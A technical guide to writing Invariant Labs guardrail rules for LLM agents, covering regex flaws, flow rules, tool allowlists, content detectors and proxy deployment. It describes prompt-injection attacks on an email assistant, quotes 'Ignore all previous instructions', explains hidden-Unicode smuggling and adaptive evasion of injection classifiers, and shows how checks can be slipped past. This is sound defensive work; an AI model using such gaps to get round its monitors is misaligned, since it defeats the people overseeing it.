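Most rules have to look at a tool's arguments as well as its name. Invariant Labs' *Tool Calls* and the project page document five kinds of pattern for this:

| Kind | Example | Matches | Watch out for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | `to: "alice@mail.com"` | That address | The dot may stand for any character |
| Regular expression | `to: r".*@disallowed.com"` | Addresses at that domain | Longer domains may match too |
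| List | `to: ["Alice", "Bob"]` | A list with Alice first and Bob second | It does not mean "Alice or Bob" |
| Wildcard | `to: *` | Any value | It places no limit on the value |
| Content type | `body: <LOCATION>` | Text in which a detector finds a place | The detector can be wrong |

The list pattern is the easiest to misread. An author who wants to forbid email to either of two people can write an ordinary condition instead:

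```
call.function.arguments.to in ["alice@mail.com", "bob@mail.com"]
```

This also compares the text exactly, so it avoids the problem with the dot. Ordinary conditions are better for numbers too. One rule on the project page contains `call1.function.arguments["x"] > 2`, and a rule for a payment tool could limit the amount the same way.

A pattern checks only the arguments it names. Invariant Labs notes that `send_email({body: <LOCATION>})` ignores everything except the body. If an email tool also accepts `cc` and `bcc`, a rule that checks only `to` still lets the agent email an outsider through either of those fields, so each needs its own rule.

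The names in a rule must also match those in the actual tool. In Invariant Labs' documentation, `send_email` takes a `recipient` in the introductory guide and a `to` in the rule reference. A developer who copies a rule from one page and a tool from the other ends up with a condition on an argument that doesn't exist.

### A pattern that lets outlook.com through

The post that launched Guardrails in April 2025 includes a rule against emailing outsiders after reading the inbox. Invariant Labs wrote its condition on the recipient like this:

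```
to: ".*@[^ourcompany.com$].*"
```

The intended meaning is "an @ followed by anything but ourcompany.com". But square brackets in a regular expression stand for one character, and a `^` just after the opening bracket means "any character except these". Inside the brackets, order and repetition have no effect, and the dollar sign is an ordinary character. The pattern therefore matches an @ followed by any character except a dot, a dollar sign or one of the letters a, c, m, n, o, p, r, u and y.

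The rule fires for `eve@evil.com` because the domain starts with "e", which is not among the nine letters. It does not fire for `eve@attacker.com` or `eve@outlook.com`, whose domains start with "a" and "o", or for Yahoo and Proton addresses. It does fire for Gmail and Hotmail addresses, so a developer who tests it with a colleague's address and a private Gmail account gets the right result both times.

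Replacing the company name changes which outside addresses the rule misses. With `[^acme.com$]`, the excluded letters are a, c, e, m and o, so the rule now misses `evil.com` as well. The pattern is also case-sensitive, so `peter@OurCompany.com` triggers a false alarm, although domain names ignore case.

The same launch post contains a much better pattern for the same purpose, in a rule about personal data:

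```
to: "^(?!.*@ourcompany.com$).*$"
```

The part in parentheses is a negative lookahead, which makes the match fail if the text fits the pattern inside it. Here that pattern describes text ending in `@ourcompany.com`, so the expression matches any other single line of text. The faulty version is still the first example on Invariant Labs' package page for version 0.3.5.

### A pattern without an end

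The first rule in Invariant Labs' introductory guide takes the opposite approach. It describes a permitted address and puts `not` in front:

```
not match(".*@company.com", call.function.arguments.recipient)
```

According to Invariant Labs' *Regex Filters*, `match` wraps Python's `re.match`, which requires the pattern to fit at the beginning of the text but accepts anything after it. In `eve@company.com.attacker.example`, the pattern fits the text up to `company.com`, so `match` returns true, `not` turns this into false, and the rule doesn't trigger. The owner of `attacker.example` controls this address, because a domain's owner can create any subdomain under it.

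An attacker could also register a domain with a longer ending, such as `company.community`. The guide's test trace doesn't expose these problems because its only email goes to `peter@external.com`, and the faulty rule fires correctly on that address. Invariant Labs repeated the rule unchanged in the later, single-page version of its documentation.

The project page's rule for the fictional company Acme has a similar flaw. Its pattern, `^[^@]*@(?!acme\\.com)`, doesn't match any address with `acme.com` straight after the @, even if more text follows. The rule therefore treats `eve@acme.com.attacker.example` as an internal address.

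In a rule without `not`, a pattern with no end anchor can block too much. The pattern `.*@disallowed.com` from the rule reference is meant to ban one domain, but if matching works like `re.match`, it also raises a false alarm on `disallowed.com.au`. Patterns after `not` need the most care, because a missing end anchor there lets attackers through.

The rule in the test program above uses this corrected condition, here with the variable renamed:

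```
not match("^[a-z0-9._+-]+@ourcompany[.]com$",
          call.function.arguments.to.lower())
```

The pattern matches a complete address, with `^` and `$` marking its beginning and end. The brackets before the @ list the characters allowed in the name. The pattern uses `[.]` for a literal dot instead of the common `\.`, because a backslash sometimes needs doubling when the policy is inside a Python string. The call to `lower()` keeps capital letters from affecting the match.

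For `eve@ourcompany.com.attacker.example`, the pattern fits as far as `ourcompany.com`. The `$` requires the text to end there, but `.attacker.example` follows, so the match fails. The `not` then makes the condition true, and the rule fires.

The table compares the four conditions by hand, with `ourcompany.com` as the permitted domain throughout.

| Recipient | Launch post, brackets | Guide, `not match` | Launch post, lookahead | Corrected |
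|---|---|---|---|---|
| `peter@ourcompany.com` | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| `eve@evil.com` | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| `eve@attacker.com` | Miss | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| `eve@ourcompany.com.attacker.example` | Miss | Miss | Fires | Fires |
| `eve@attacker.com, peter@ourcompany.com` | Miss | Miss | Miss | Fires |
| `Attacker` | Miss | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| `peter@OurCompany.com` | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | Silent |

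Some email tools accept several recipients in one comma-separated string. The lookahead checks only how this string ends, so an attacker can get past it by having the agent put a colleague's address last. The corrected pattern catches this because it allows neither commas nor a second @, but it also raises a false alarm when the string contains two colleagues' addresses. If the tool takes a list of addresses, the rule can test each one with `(address: str) in call.function.arguments.to`.

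Web addresses are harder to check with a pattern. Browsers treat text before an @ in the address as a user name, so `https://ourcompany.com@attacker.example` leads to the attacker's site. OpenAI's *URL Filter*, a check in a different guardrail product, splits the address into its parts, compares them with a list of permitted sites and can reject addresses that contain a user name. An Invariant rule writer can import a Python function that does the same.

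### Searching for words in messages

The function `match` can also mislead authors who want to find a word or a link somewhere in a message. One of Invariant Labs' examples is meant to check whether a message contains a web address:

```
match("https?://[^\s]+", msg.content)
```

Because `match` starts at the beginning of the text, this rule finds only messages that open with a web address. In the accompanying trace, the user writes "Respond with http://example.com" and the assistant replies with just the address. The rule catches that reply but would miss it if the assistant had put "Here it is:" in front. The error message is "Must not link to example.com", but the pattern matches any web address.

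Invariant Labs recommends starting a pattern with `.*` so that it matches anywhere. This works within one line, but a dot in Python does not normally match a line break, so `.*[Cc]ompetitor.*` would miss the word "competitor" in the second paragraph. The function `find` is safer because it returns every occurrence. For a plain word, `"competitor" in msg.content.lower()` is even simpler.

Such word tests cause their own false alarms and can also miss matches. Invariant Labs' documentation on flows has a rule that forbids `send_email` after a user message containing "send". It fires if the user mentions a "sender" but not if the message begins with "Send" and doesn't contain "send" in lowercase.

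### When the order of events is not enough

An order condition can catch attacks that can't be seen in any single call. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes several agent guardrails that check only the call the agent is about to make. It also describes 483 recorded attacks in which harmless calls lead up to a harmful last step. But the flow operator tests only which event came first, which causes both false alarms and missed attacks.

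Suppose the user asks the assistant in the morning to check the inbox for a message from Peter, and in the afternoon to email an unrelated order to a supplier. If both requests are in one trace, the rule against sending outside email after reading the inbox blocks the order and every later outside email in that trace.

If an agent handles unrelated tasks in random order and k of them read the inbox, an outside email gets through only if it comes before all k readings, which has a probability of 1/(k + 1). On average, one reading therefore blocks half of the outside emails, and four block 80%.

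Adding a detector reduces these false alarms but does not remove them. The rule in the guide's second example forbids `send_email` if a detector has found a prompt injection in the inbox. In the test trace, the user asks the assistant to check the inbox and send a report to the manager. The inbox contains an attacker's email with the text "Ignore all previous instructions". The assistant then writes to `manager@company.com`, as the user asked, and the rule fires even though the agent did nothing wrong, as far as the trace shows. Anyone who can email the user could therefore stop the assistant from sending email for the rest of the trace. This may be acceptable if it prevents a leak, but the developer should know about it.

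*VIGIL* (2026) describes a policy language for checking what agents do with packaged instructions called skills. It states that rules often need to require two steps to use the same value, as well as to happen in a certain order. The Invariant language can check whether the values match by comparing fields of two events. For example, a rule on the project page lets the assistant reply only to the sender of an email it has read.

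That rule works when the assistant has read one email, but once it has read emails from two different senders, it can no longer write to anyone. Suppose it has read emails from Peter and Alice. A reply to Peter breaks the rule because his address differs from Alice's, and a reply to Alice breaks it because hers differs from Peter's. The intended rule would forbid only recipients who match none of the senders, but such a condition is difficult to express in the language. A custom Python function could collect the senders and make the comparison.

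*AgentTrust* (2026) argues more broadly that a rule matching a harmful action must also match its harmless counterpart. The paper's own rules for cloud systems raised overall accuracy only from 48% to 56% on cases that had not been used to write them. On database operations, where the result depends more on the meaning of an action, accuracy stayed at 29%. These figures come from other rules in another field, so they do not measure the Invariant language. The argument also applies only when the two cases look identical to the rule. An Invariant rule can distinguish an email sent before the inbox was opened from one sent afterwards, but it cannot distinguish an honest order to a supplier from a leak if both are sent after the inbox was opened.

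The rule misses a violation when the two events are in different traces, which can happen with one agent or several. For example, an assistant reads the inbox on Monday and saves a summary in `notes.txt`. On Tuesday, in a new session, it opens the file and emails the contents to a stranger. The rule doesn't match because Tuesday's trace has no call to `get_inbox`. If all the steps were in one trace, the rule would match even though the summary was saved to a file, because the arrow would still match the inbox read followed by the email.

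A developer can close this gap by treating `read_file` as another source of private data, but the rule will then also fire after the agent reads a harmless file. Starting a new trace for each task prevents the false alarm about the supplier, but it creates more ways for private data to pass from one trace to the next.

Using the wrong arrow can also make a rule miss violations. The guide's inbox rule uses `->`, but the explanation beneath it uses `~>`, which matches only when the second event immediately follows the first. In the guide's trace, the assistant writes "Inbox checked. Preparing to send a report." between reading the inbox and sending the email. If a developer copied the arrow from the explanation, the rule would probably miss the email whenever the assistant made such a remark before sending it. The later version of the documentation uses `->` in both places.

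### Counting retries

The upper limit of ten later calls in Invariant Labs' retry rule for `check_status` has no effect, because any trace with three or more calls has some starting call that satisfies the rule.

Invariant Labs documents that the limit works, so a developer should test the installed version with a trace of twelve calls. If the rule fires, the limit has no effect.

To make the limit apply to the whole trace, the author can drop the starting call and put everything inside the block:

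```
from invariant import count

raise "between three and ten status checks" if:
    count(min=3, max=10):
        (check: ToolCall)
        check is tool:check_status
```

The rule now has only one set of assignments to count, so it fires for three to ten calls but not for eleven. This is useful for sorting recorded traces by loop length. To stop a loop while the agent runs, `min=3` is enough.

Even without the faulty limit, the rule does not really detect retries. Invariant Labs describes a retry loop as an agent repeating a call "without any change in the input or output", but the rule compares neither. An agent that checks three different servers once each would trigger it. If the tool takes a `server` argument, the author can require the same value each time:

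```
raise "same server checked three times" if:
    (a: ToolCall) -> (b: ToolCall)
    b -> (c: ToolCall)
    a is tool:check_status
    b is tool:check_status
    c is tool:check_status
    a.function.arguments.server == b.function.arguments.server
    b.function.arguments.server == c.function.arguments.server
```

This still fires on an agent that sensibly checks one server every ten minutes during a long installation. To allow that, the author would have to raise the number of repetitions or also compare the outputs.

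### Forbidding some tools or allowing only some

The rules so far forbid particular behaviour, and the checker allows everything else. If someone gives the email assistant a new `share_folder` tool, the rules about `send_email` don't apply to it, so the assistant can share private files with outsiders until someone notices and writes another rule.

The guide describes the purpose of rules as limiting an agent to "a safe and intended subset" of its abilities. The published example for groups of tools does not do this. It raises an error if the tool's name is in `["send_email", "delete_file"]`, so any tool missing from that list is allowed. Putting `not` in front turns a list of banned tools into an allowlist:

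```
raise "tool not on the approved list" if:
    (call: ToolCall)
    not (call.function.name in
         ["get_inbox", "read_calendar", "send_email"])
```

The rule fires on `share_folder` because the name is not on the list. It also fires on every other unapproved tool, including one that a tool server adds without notifying the developer. The two test traces for this rule are a call to an approved tool and a call to an invented one.

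Other products build this approach into their design. LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* has separate "allow" and "deny" rules for tool names. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a checker that carries out a call only if a policy permits it, and otherwise sends feedback to the model. In the Invariant language, users have to write an allowlist as a prohibition. One rule cannot cancel another's error, so two allowlists permit only the tools that appear on both. If one team approves only `get_inbox` and `send_email`, and another adds a second rule approving only `create_event`, the agent cannot use any tools. Each agent should therefore have a single allowlist that all teams edit.

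An allowlist needs regular upkeep. Someone has to add each new tool, and a renamed tool stops working until its new name is on the list. Invariant Labs presents as an advantage that one team can maintain the rules without changing the agent's code while another team develops the agent. With an allowlist, the two teams have to coordinate, because a new version of the agent may fail until the security team updates the list. Users soon report a tool that doesn't work, though, whereas nobody has a reason to check an outdated list of banned tools, because the agent keeps working.

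Wildcards reduce the work. One of LiteLLM's examples allows every tool whose name starts with `mcp__github_`, and someone writing an Invariant rule can get the same effect with `match("^mcp__github_", call.function.name)`. But such a pattern also approves any tool the GitHub server adds later, including ones that delete or publish something. Wildcards are therefore better suited to servers that only return public information, such as documentation.

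An allowlist of names also doesn't limit what the agent does with an approved tool. The list above permits `send_email` to anyone, so the assistant still needs the rule about recipients. Approving a tool that runs shell commands or Python code permits almost anything the computer can do. It is usually safer to leave such a tool off the list and give the agent several narrow tools whose arguments a rule can check.

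## Choosing content detectors

An order condition alone blocks a lot of legitimate work, so most policies also test what a message contains. The language includes a library of detectors for this, ranging from simple text patterns to calls to another language model.

| Detector | Method | Returns | Threshold | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `secrets` | Text patterns | Types of credential found | None | Misses other types of credential |
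| `match`, `find` | Regular expressions | True or false; list of matches | None | The pattern is too loose or too narrow |
| `unicode` | Character categories | Categories found | None | The author picks the wrong category |
| `copyright` | Search for licence notices | Names of licences | Unclear | Misses copied text without a notice |
| `python_code` | Parsing | Imports, function calls, syntax errors | None | Misses indirect calls |
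| `semgrep` | Static analysis | List of issues | None | Misses whatever its patterns don't cover |
| `pii` | Presidio library | Personal data found | None documented | Fires on everyday names and places |
| `moderated` | Classifier | True or false | 0.5, adjustable by category | Misses unusual wording |
| `prompt_injection` | Classifier | True or false | Unclear | Misses reworded attacks |
| `is_similar` | Sentence embeddings | True or false | Three named levels or a number | Fires on loosely related text |
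| `ocr` | Text recognition | Text found in an image | None | Misreads or overlooks text |
| `llm` | Language model | A written answer | None | The answer has an unexpected form |
| `llm_confirm` | Language model | True or false | None | The model misjudges the text |

Most of these take a string or a list of strings. `semgrep` also needs the name of the programming language, `is_similar` needs a text to compare with, and `ocr` takes an encoded image.

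The two thresholds marked "unclear" appear in examples but not in the functions' documented parameters. The rule reference uses `threshold=0.75` with `copyright`, and the package page uses `threshold=0.7` with `prompt_injection`. The category setting of `moderated` is `cat_threshold` in the definition but `cat_thresholds` in the examples. Python normally raises an error when a call uses an unknown parameter name, so a developer should run a rule that uses any of these settings once before relying on it.

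### Credentials, hidden characters and licence notices

Invariant Labs' *Secret Tokens and Credentials* lists four types that `secrets` can return: GitHub tokens, AWS access keys, Azure storage keys and Slack tokens. The sample messages include near misses, such as a GitHub token that is four characters too short, which the page labels invalid. Patterns this strict should cause few false alarms. But passwords and OpenAI keys are not on the list, so a rule about those needs its own pattern:

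```
len(find("sk-[A-Za-z0-9_-]{20,}", output.content)) > 0
```

The `secrets` detector usually works better on the text the agent reads than on the text it sends. An attacker can instruct the agent to encode a key before sending it, so that the detector's patterns no longer match, but can't control how the key looked in the original file.

The `unicode` detector is meant to catch text that people cannot see but a model can read. Balunović and colleagues mention hidden-character attacks as a class that older injection detectors would miss because they weren't trained on such text. The `unicode` detector sorts characters by Unicode category, such as `Ll` for lowercase letters. According to Invariant Labs' *Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections*, it looks for all categories by default. A rule that names no categories will therefore fire on almost every message, since a single lowercase letter triggers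 it.

The example on that page searches for private-use characters, category `Co`, and its sample trace appears to contain a hidden message that the rule catches. The rule matches only because of a notation error in the sample, which writes each hidden character as `\u` followed by five hexadecimal digits. JSON's `\u` escape takes only four, so `\uE013A` becomes a private-use character followed by a visible "A". Read with all five digits, the codes are variation selectors, invisible characters that normally determine which of two forms of a symbol is displayed. If each selector stands for one byte, a common way to hide text, they spell "Just say hi." Variation selectors belong to category `Mn`, so the rule would miss this message if it were encoded correctly.

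Attackers also hide text in Unicode's tag characters, which belong to category `Cf`. Adding `Mn` and `Cf` to the list would catch both methods, but `Mn` also contains Hindi vowel signs, and `Cf` contains the joiners used in some emoji. A custom Python function that looks only for the ranges U+E0000 to U+E007F and U+E0100 to U+E01EF would cause fewer false alarms. The blog post *How I Built an OCR-Based Defense Against Prompt Injection* describes turning web text into an image and reading it back with text recognition, which removes anything invisible but keeps visible instructions.

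The `copyright` detector, described in Invariant Labs' *Copyrighted Content*, returns licence names such as `GNU_AGPL_V3` and `MIT_LICENSE`. It looks for the licence notice, so it misses code that an agent copied without one. The sample rule flags even code under the MIT licence, which permits reuse. A company worried about particular licences can check the returned list for their names.

### Code that the agent is about to run

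`python_code` parses Python code into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the program, according to Invariant Labs' *Code Validation*. A rule can then check which modules the code imports and which functions it calls. This is more precise than a text search, which would also match the word `eval` in a comment. But the parser only finds names that are written directly in the code. If a program assembles the name `eval` from two strings and looks up the function while running, `eval` does not appear among the calls.

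The sample rule for `eval` passes the assistant's whole message to the parser, which works in the sample trace because the message contains only code. If the assistant writes "Here is the script:" before the code, the message isn't valid Python, and the rule may find no function calls. Parsing the argument of the tool that runs the code is safer, as is adding a second rule that fires when `syntax_error` is true. `python_code` also has an `ipython_mode` setting for notebooks, which accept shell commands that ordinary Python does not.

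Semgrep is a separate static analysis tool that checks code against patterns for risky constructs. In Invariant Labs' example, the agent is about to download a script and pipe it into the shell `bash`. If the agent saved the script with one tool call and ran it with the next, neither command would contain the whole pattern. Detecting it would require a flow rule that connects the two calls.

### Personal data, moderation and similar topics

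The `pii` function relies on Presidio, a Microsoft library for finding personal data. Presidio uses patterns for items with a fixed format, such as card numbers, and a trained language model for names and places. By default, the function looks for every type of personal data that Presidio supports, according to Invariant Labs' *PII Detection*.

That default makes it almost useless on an inbox, because nearly every email contains a name and an address. One of the sample rules forbids outside email after any tool output with personal data. For the email assistant, this amounts to forbidding all outside email once it has read the inbox. Naming the type makes the condition more selective:

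```
any(pii(inbox.content, ["CREDIT_CARD"]))
```

In the sample trace for that rule, the agent reads meeting notes with a credit card number and emails a summary that leaves the number out. The rule still fires because it checks what the agent read. Checking the body of the email instead would let this summary through, but would miss a card number that the agent encoded or spelled out in words. The better choice depends on whether the rule is mainly meant to catch careless leaks or attacks.

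The labels `<LOCATION>`, `<PERSON>` and `<MODERATED>` in argument patterns also depend on a model's estimate, although the rule imports no detector.

For `moderated`, which looks for hateful, sexual or violent text, Invariant Labs' *Moderated and Toxic Content* names two possible models: KoalaAI's Text-Moderation, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's moderation service. The page doesn't specify which is the default, so a developer should set the `model` parameter. The OpenAI option sends the text to another company. The detector fires when a score exceeds 0.5, but developers can set a lower limit for a category, as one example does with 0.15 for threatening hate speech. A lower limit catches more threats but also raises more false alarms.

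*diverse derived malicious prompts bypass KoalaAI Text-Moderation*, a message to KoalaAI's maintainers, reports that variations of malicious prompts get past the model. Even perfect moderation would not stop prompt injection, because an injected instruction can be a polite request to forward the inbox, with nothing toxic in it.

`is_similar` compares meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. An example rule in Invariant Labs' *Sentence similarity* uses it to stop emails about cats, including ones that never use the word. The rule's writer can choose `might_resemble` (the loosest level and the default), `same_topic` or `very_similar`, or set a number. Texts on the same topic can have different intents, so the cat rule could also stop an email reminding staff not to discuss cats.

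### Text inside images

Screenshots and uploaded pictures can contain planted instructions too. The `ocr` function extracts their text with the open-source program Tesseract, and a rule can pass the result to any other detector. This check fails if either step does, for example when Tesseract misses faint text that the agent's model can read.

Invariant Labs' *Images* has an example that is meant to find injections in both the text and the images of a user's message. It puts the two checks on separate lines:

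```
prompt_injection(text(msg))
prompt_injection(ocr_results)
```

All the lines of a rule have to hold, so this one fires only if the detector finds an injection in both the text and the image. An attacker who uses only one of them gets through. Connecting the checks with `or`, or writing two rules, would cover either case. Snyk Labs also lists HTML parsing among the product's tools for finding hidden threats.

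### Asking a language model

A rule can use `llm` to send any question to a language model and get a written answer. `llm_confirm` checks whether a description is true of a text and returns true or false. Invariant Labs' *LLM-as-Guardrail* lists OpenAI's GPT-4o as the default for both, with GPT-4o mini as the only alternative. Both models date from 2024 and are now well behind current ones.

A question to a model can cover things that are hard to capture in a pattern, such as whether a user is hinting that they want administrator rights. But one example with `llm` compares the answer with the exact text `"YES"`, so a reply of "Yes" or "YES." counts as no injection. `llm_confirm` avoids that problem. Both functions use a temperature of 0.2, which allows some random variation in the answers. The judging model also reads the attacker's text, which can contain instructions for the judge as well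 as for the agent.

A rule can check whether the agent's action fits its task, rather than whether a text looks suspicious. *Prompt Injection Detection*, a component of OpenAI's guardrail product, uses a model to compare each proposed tool call with the user's goal before the tool runs. An Invariant rule can imitate this by passing the user's request and the outgoing email to `llm_confirm`. If a trace contains two requests, the rule may fire on a legitimate email, because the checker tries every combination of request and email, and an email that correctly answers the second request may not fit the first.

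Invariant Labs warns that a policy with a model call "will naturally have high latency" and suggests sentence similarity where speed matters. It gives no figures, but core0-io's *Pipeline · Phase 5*, the documentation of another guard for agents, estimates 2 to 10 seconds per call for that guard's model check. At that rate, checking 20 tool outputs one after another would add 40 to 200 seconds to an agent's run. Each call also costs money and sends the content to the model's provider. In core0-io's product, cheaper checks stop most malicious actions before they reach the model, so most of the spending on model calls goes to checking harmless actions.

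The same approach makes sense here because a rule that checks only the output of `get_website` should need fewer model calls than one that checks every message. The documentation does not specify whether the checker tests the tool's name before it calls the model, but a developer can find out by counting the requests to OpenAI during a test run.

Pattern matching takes almost no time, model calls take the longest, and classifiers fall in between. A classifier can run on the developer's own machine, and HikmaAI offers a compressed, 233-megabyte copy of the model behind `prompt_injection`. Invariant Labs advertises its hosted checking service as "low-latency", but that description is unlikely to fit a rule that has to wait for GPT-4o.

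### The model behind `prompt_injection`

In a documentation change called *added disclaimer*, Invariant Labs identified the model as `deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2`, a small language model that ProtectAI trained to sort text into injections and normal prompts. The same change weakened the description of the function from "Detects" to "Attempts to detect".

Balunović and colleagues tested this model in 2024 on comments about a product, as part of their work on the Slack link attack. They used the results to argue that injection detection is "highly unreliable".

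| Customer comment | Label | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, with a mention of the customer's token | Injection | 0.9914 | No, false alarm |
| The customer doesn't like the product | Safe | 1.0000 | Yes |
| Praise, with a comparison to another website | Safe | 1.0000 | Yes |
| Praise, with a request to put a link containing the token in the summary | Safe | 0.5896 | No, miss |
| The customer thinks it's terrible | Safe | 1.0000 | Yes |

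The score is the model's confidence in the label it chose. For the missed comment, that left a probability of about 0.41 that it was an injection, so a threshold of 0.4 would have caught it. No sensible threshold would have prevented the false alarm, which scored 0.99. The example on the package page uses a threshold of 0.7, and a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses.

The company nevertheless later offered the same model in its product. The paper's list of built-in predicates has no injection detector, although the July 2024 version of Invariant Labs' project page already advertised one.

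ProtectAI's own results are much better. The description published with its model, *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, reports a test on 20,000 prompts from datasets that were not used in training. The model caught 99.74% of the injections, 91.59% of its alarms were correct, and its overall accuracy was 95.25%. These figures imply that the test contained about 10,090 injections and 9,910 harmless prompts. The model missed about 26 of the injections and raised false alarms on about 920 of the harmless prompts (9.3%).

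Half of the prompts in that test were injections, but almost everything an email assistant reads is harmless. Suppose one tool output in 1,000 contains an injection. At ProtectAI's rates, the classifier would probably catch it but would also raise about 93 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. A rule that blocks the agent at every alarm would make the agent hard to use.

ProtectAI trained this version of the model only on English injections. According to HikmaAI, the model accepts at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words, and many web pages are longer. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, Meta's description of a similar classifier, recommends splitting long texts and checking the parts in parallel. This covers the whole text but gives the model more chances to be wrong. If each part had a 9.3% false-alarm rate and errors were independent, a harmless text split into ten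 parts would trigger at least one alarm 62% of the time. Invariant Labs does not document how `prompt_injection` handles long text, so a developer should test it with an injection at the end of a long page.

The task is also hard to define. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally. Meta dropped the label from the second version because it found the objective "too broad to be useful".

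Developers who want a different classifier can call one from a custom Python function. One candidate is PIGuard, which Mozilla.ai's documentation covers on its *InjecGuard* page. PIGuard returns the probability of an injection, so the rule can set its own threshold.

### When the attacker can keep trying

Figures like ProtectAI's come from a fixed set of prompts. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and changes the text until it gets through. ProtectAI's model is public, so an attacker can download it and test any number of versions of the text in private before sending an email.

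Even a very low miss rate offers little protection against this. If each new version had a 0.26% chance of getting through, as in ProtectAI's test, an attacker would need about 385 attempts on average and would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. This assumes the attempts are independent. A real attacker would probably need fewer, because the classifier's score shows which changes help.

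*How I Built an OCR-Based Defense Against Prompt Injection* summarises a recent paper, "The Attacker Moves Second", whose adaptive attacks got past all 12 published defences it tested, generally with success rates above 90%. The same post reports that Google DeepMind's best defences inside the model failed 53.6% of the time against adaptive attacks. These figures are second-hand and cover several kinds of defence, so they don't give a miss rate for `prompt_injection`. But they are a good reason not to rely on ProtectAI's 99.74% when someone is actively trying to get past the detector.

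An attacker can adjust planted instructions to get past a classifier but doesn't write the user's access keys or card numbers. The `secrets` and `pii` detectors therefore remain useful for recognising sensitive data when the agent reads it.

### Deterministic rules with uncertain conditions

The introductory guide describes the rules as "both strict and fuzzy", which is more accurate than the "expressive deterministic rules" Invariant Labs promised in its launch post. Five of the 18 sample rules in the rule reference depend on the `pii` or `prompt_injection` detectors.

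The matching is deterministic, so the checker returns the same result whenever the trace and the detector outputs are the same. A classifier with fixed settings will normally also return the same score for the same text. A repeatable result can still be wrong, in which case the same input will produce the same error each time.

This example uses invented numbers to show how a classifier's errors affect the rules that use it. An email assistant runs 1,000 times and reads the inbox each time. In 20 runs, an attacker's email makes it send private mail to an outsider. The other 980 runs are harmless, and in 300 of them the assistant has a good reason to email an outsider. The classifier misses 10% of the attacks and falsely flags 5% of the harmless inboxes, at the same rate whether or not the assistant then emails an outsider.

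| Rule fires on | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inbox that the classifier flags | 18 | 2 | 49 |
| Any outside email after reading the inbox | 20 | 0 | 300 |
| An outside email after reading a flagged inbox | 18 | 2 | 15 |

Combining the conditions reduces the interruptions from 300 to 15, because a harmless run is now interrupted only if it includes an outside email and also triggers a false alarm from the classifier. But the combined rule misses the same two attacks as the classifier alone. If attackers rewrote their emails until the classifier missed 90% of them, the combined rule would catch only two of the 20 attacks, while the order rule would still catch all 20.

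The order rule does so well partly because every attack in the example ends in an outside email. If an attacker instead got the assistant to delete messages, neither the order rule nor the combined rule would fire. The classifier on its own might still flag the inbox.

Invariant Labs recommends classifiers only as a first line of defence, backed by rules on data flow and tool use, but developers can easily misapply this advice. The example that follows it in *Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections* puts the classifier and the flow condition in the same rule, so an attack that the classifier misses meets no further obstacle. To provide a second defence, the flow restriction has to be a rule of its own:

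```
from invariant.detectors import prompt_injection

raise "no payment after reading the inbox" if:
    (inbox: ToolOutput) -> (payment: ToolCall)
    inbox is tool:get_inbox
    payment is tool:make_payment

raise "no outside email after a suspicious inbox" if:
    (inbox: ToolOutput) -> (email: ToolCall)
    inbox is tool:get_inbox
    email is tool:send_email({ to: "^(?!.*@ourcompany.com$).*$" })
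    prompt_injection(inbox.content)
```

The first rule is strict because the assistant rarely needs to make payments and a wrong one could be expensive. The second accepts some risk so that people can still use the assistant for ordinary correspondence. If that risk is too high, the author can replace the classifier with a list of approved outside recipients, which an attacker cannot change by rewording an email.

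## Installing the checker around an agent and its MCP tools

A developer can run the same rules in four places. The location determines which events the checker can inspect and whether it can still stop them.

| Where the rules run | What the checker sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| On saved traces | Whatever the log recorded | Nothing, because the run is over |
| In the agent's own loop | Every message, call and output that the program passes to it | A tool call before it runs, and an output before the model reads it |
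| In Gateway, between agent and model | The conversation sent to the model, and the response | A tool call, by withholding the response that contains it |
| In Gateway, between agent and MCP server | Calls to that server, and its outputs | A call before it reaches the server, and an output before it reaches the agent |

### Saved traces and live monitoring

To search saved traces, a program loads each one and passes it to a policy. This sketch assumes a file with one trace per line:

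```
import json
from invariant.analyzer import LocalPolicy

policy = LocalPolicy.from_string(open("rules.txt").read())
for line in open("traces.jsonl"):
    result = policy.analyze(json.loads(line))
    if result.errors:
        print(result.errors)
```

Running a new rule over last month's traces shows how many runs it would have interrupted. The rule may also flag several problems in one run, although blocking the first one live would have changed the rest of that run.

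For live protection without a proxy, the developer calls a monitor inside the loop that runs the agent. This version simplifies an example that Invariant Labs published in November 2024, and it leaves out the code that ends the loop:

```
while True:
    reply = call_model(messages)
    monitor.check(messages, [reply])     # before any tool runs
    messages.append(reply)
    outputs = run_tools(reply["tool_calls"])
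    monitor.check(messages, outputs)     # before the model reads them
    messages.extend(outputs)
```

If a rule fires, the monitor raises an exception, and the program can drop the tool call or end the session. Invariant Labs marks checking tool outputs as optional, but without that check, a rule against access keys in tool outputs cannot stop a key from reaching the model.

The original example creates the monitor with `raise_unhandled=True`. Judging by the name, a violation might otherwise raise no exception, so the setting is worth copying and testing. For agents built with the LangChain framework, the `MonitoringAgentExecutor` wrapper makes the checks automatically.

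### One request through Gateway

Gateway moves these checks out of the agent's program. Invariant Labs released it on 6 March 2025, before Guardrails, and Invariant Labs' *Invariant Gateway* (2025), the launch post, concentrates on recording agents' conversations in Explorer. To add rules, the developer changes the address of the model provider and sends two extra headers:

```
client = OpenAI(
    base_url=GATEWAY_ADDRESS,
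    default_headers={
        "Invariant-Authorization": "Bearer " + INVARIANT_KEY,
        "Invariant-Guardrails": rules.encode("unicode_escape"),
    },
)
```

The call to `encode` is necessary because a rule has several lines and an HTTP header cannot contain line breaks. With the rule about Peter in the header, the attack on the email assistant would go like this:

1. The user asks for a reply to Peter. The assistant's program sends the conversation to Gateway instead of OpenAI.
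2. Gateway takes the trace from the request. It supports OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, in which the program sends the whole conversation every time.
3. Gateway checks the trace and forwards the request. The model responds with a call to `get_inbox`. Gateway checks the trace again with this call added, finds no match and returns the response.
4. The program runs `get_inbox` and sends a new request, which now includes the emails from Peter and the attacker.
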